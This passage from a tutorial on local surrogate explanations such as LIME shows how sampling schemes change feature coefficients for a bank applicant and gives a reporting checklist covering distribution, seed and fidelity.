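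| Query points | Coefficient of x₁ | Coefficient of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Real rows from the whole dataset | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Independent draws from the whole dataset | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlated noise around the applicant, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Independent noise around the applicant, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The first two rows give x₁ opposite signs. In the real data, x₁ and x₂ are usually both high or both low, so their product is mostly positive. Independent draws produce as many negative products as positive ones. The change of sign therefore suggests that the two features interact, which neither explanation would show alone.

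Around the applicant, the two schemes agree that both features raise the output but disagree about which matters more. An explanation should therefore report the signs without ranking the features. If a reader needs a ranking, the reader's question must determine which scheme to use. For someone changing only one input, the last row is the relevant one.

When narrowing the neighbourhood doesn't make the signs agree, it can help to change the disputed feature alone in a few real rows. If the output never changes, the model probably ignores that feature there, and the feature's coefficient under training-data sampling reflects its correlation with other features. If the output jumps, the instance may lie near a threshold, where a linear surrogate is a poor choice under any scheme.

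### What to report

Coefficients reported without their neighbourhood can carry almost no information. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it narrows the possible models to a less complex set. They prove that a gradient at one point is not informative in this sense when the model could be any differentiable function, because the function can behave in almost any way a short distance away. One remedy is to state that the explanation holds throughout a region. Reporting a surrogate with its sampling distribution and its error under that distribution makes a weaker statement of the same kind, because it limits only the average error, not the error at every point.

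*Local Additive Feature Attribution* includes a reporting checklist for this family of methods. For sampling, a report needs at least the following items, filled in here for the applicant in the last example:

- **Distribution:** independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each feature.
- **Data or ranges used:** 1,000 bank records, which supplied the means and standard deviations for scaling the features.
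- **Centre:** the applicant, at (1, 1).
- **Kernel width:** no kernel. Otherwise, the report should give the kernel's formula as well, since published versions of LIME's differ.
- **Number of query points:** 5,000, all equally weighted. With a kernel, the effective number belongs here too.
- **Random seed:** 17, along with the spread of the coefficients over several other seeds.
- **Fidelity:** an R² of 0.61 on new points from the same distribution, and −0.30 on the bank's records as a whole.

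The two fidelity figures show the reader that the explanation should not be applied too widely. The surrogate captures a fair part of the model's behaviour around this applicant, but it does worse than a constant prediction across all the bank's customers. Sokol and colleagues recommend fixing the seed as the only way to reproduce a random sample exactly. Someone repeating the analysis would also need the software version, the penalty and any bins, because each can change the coefficients even when the query points are identical.
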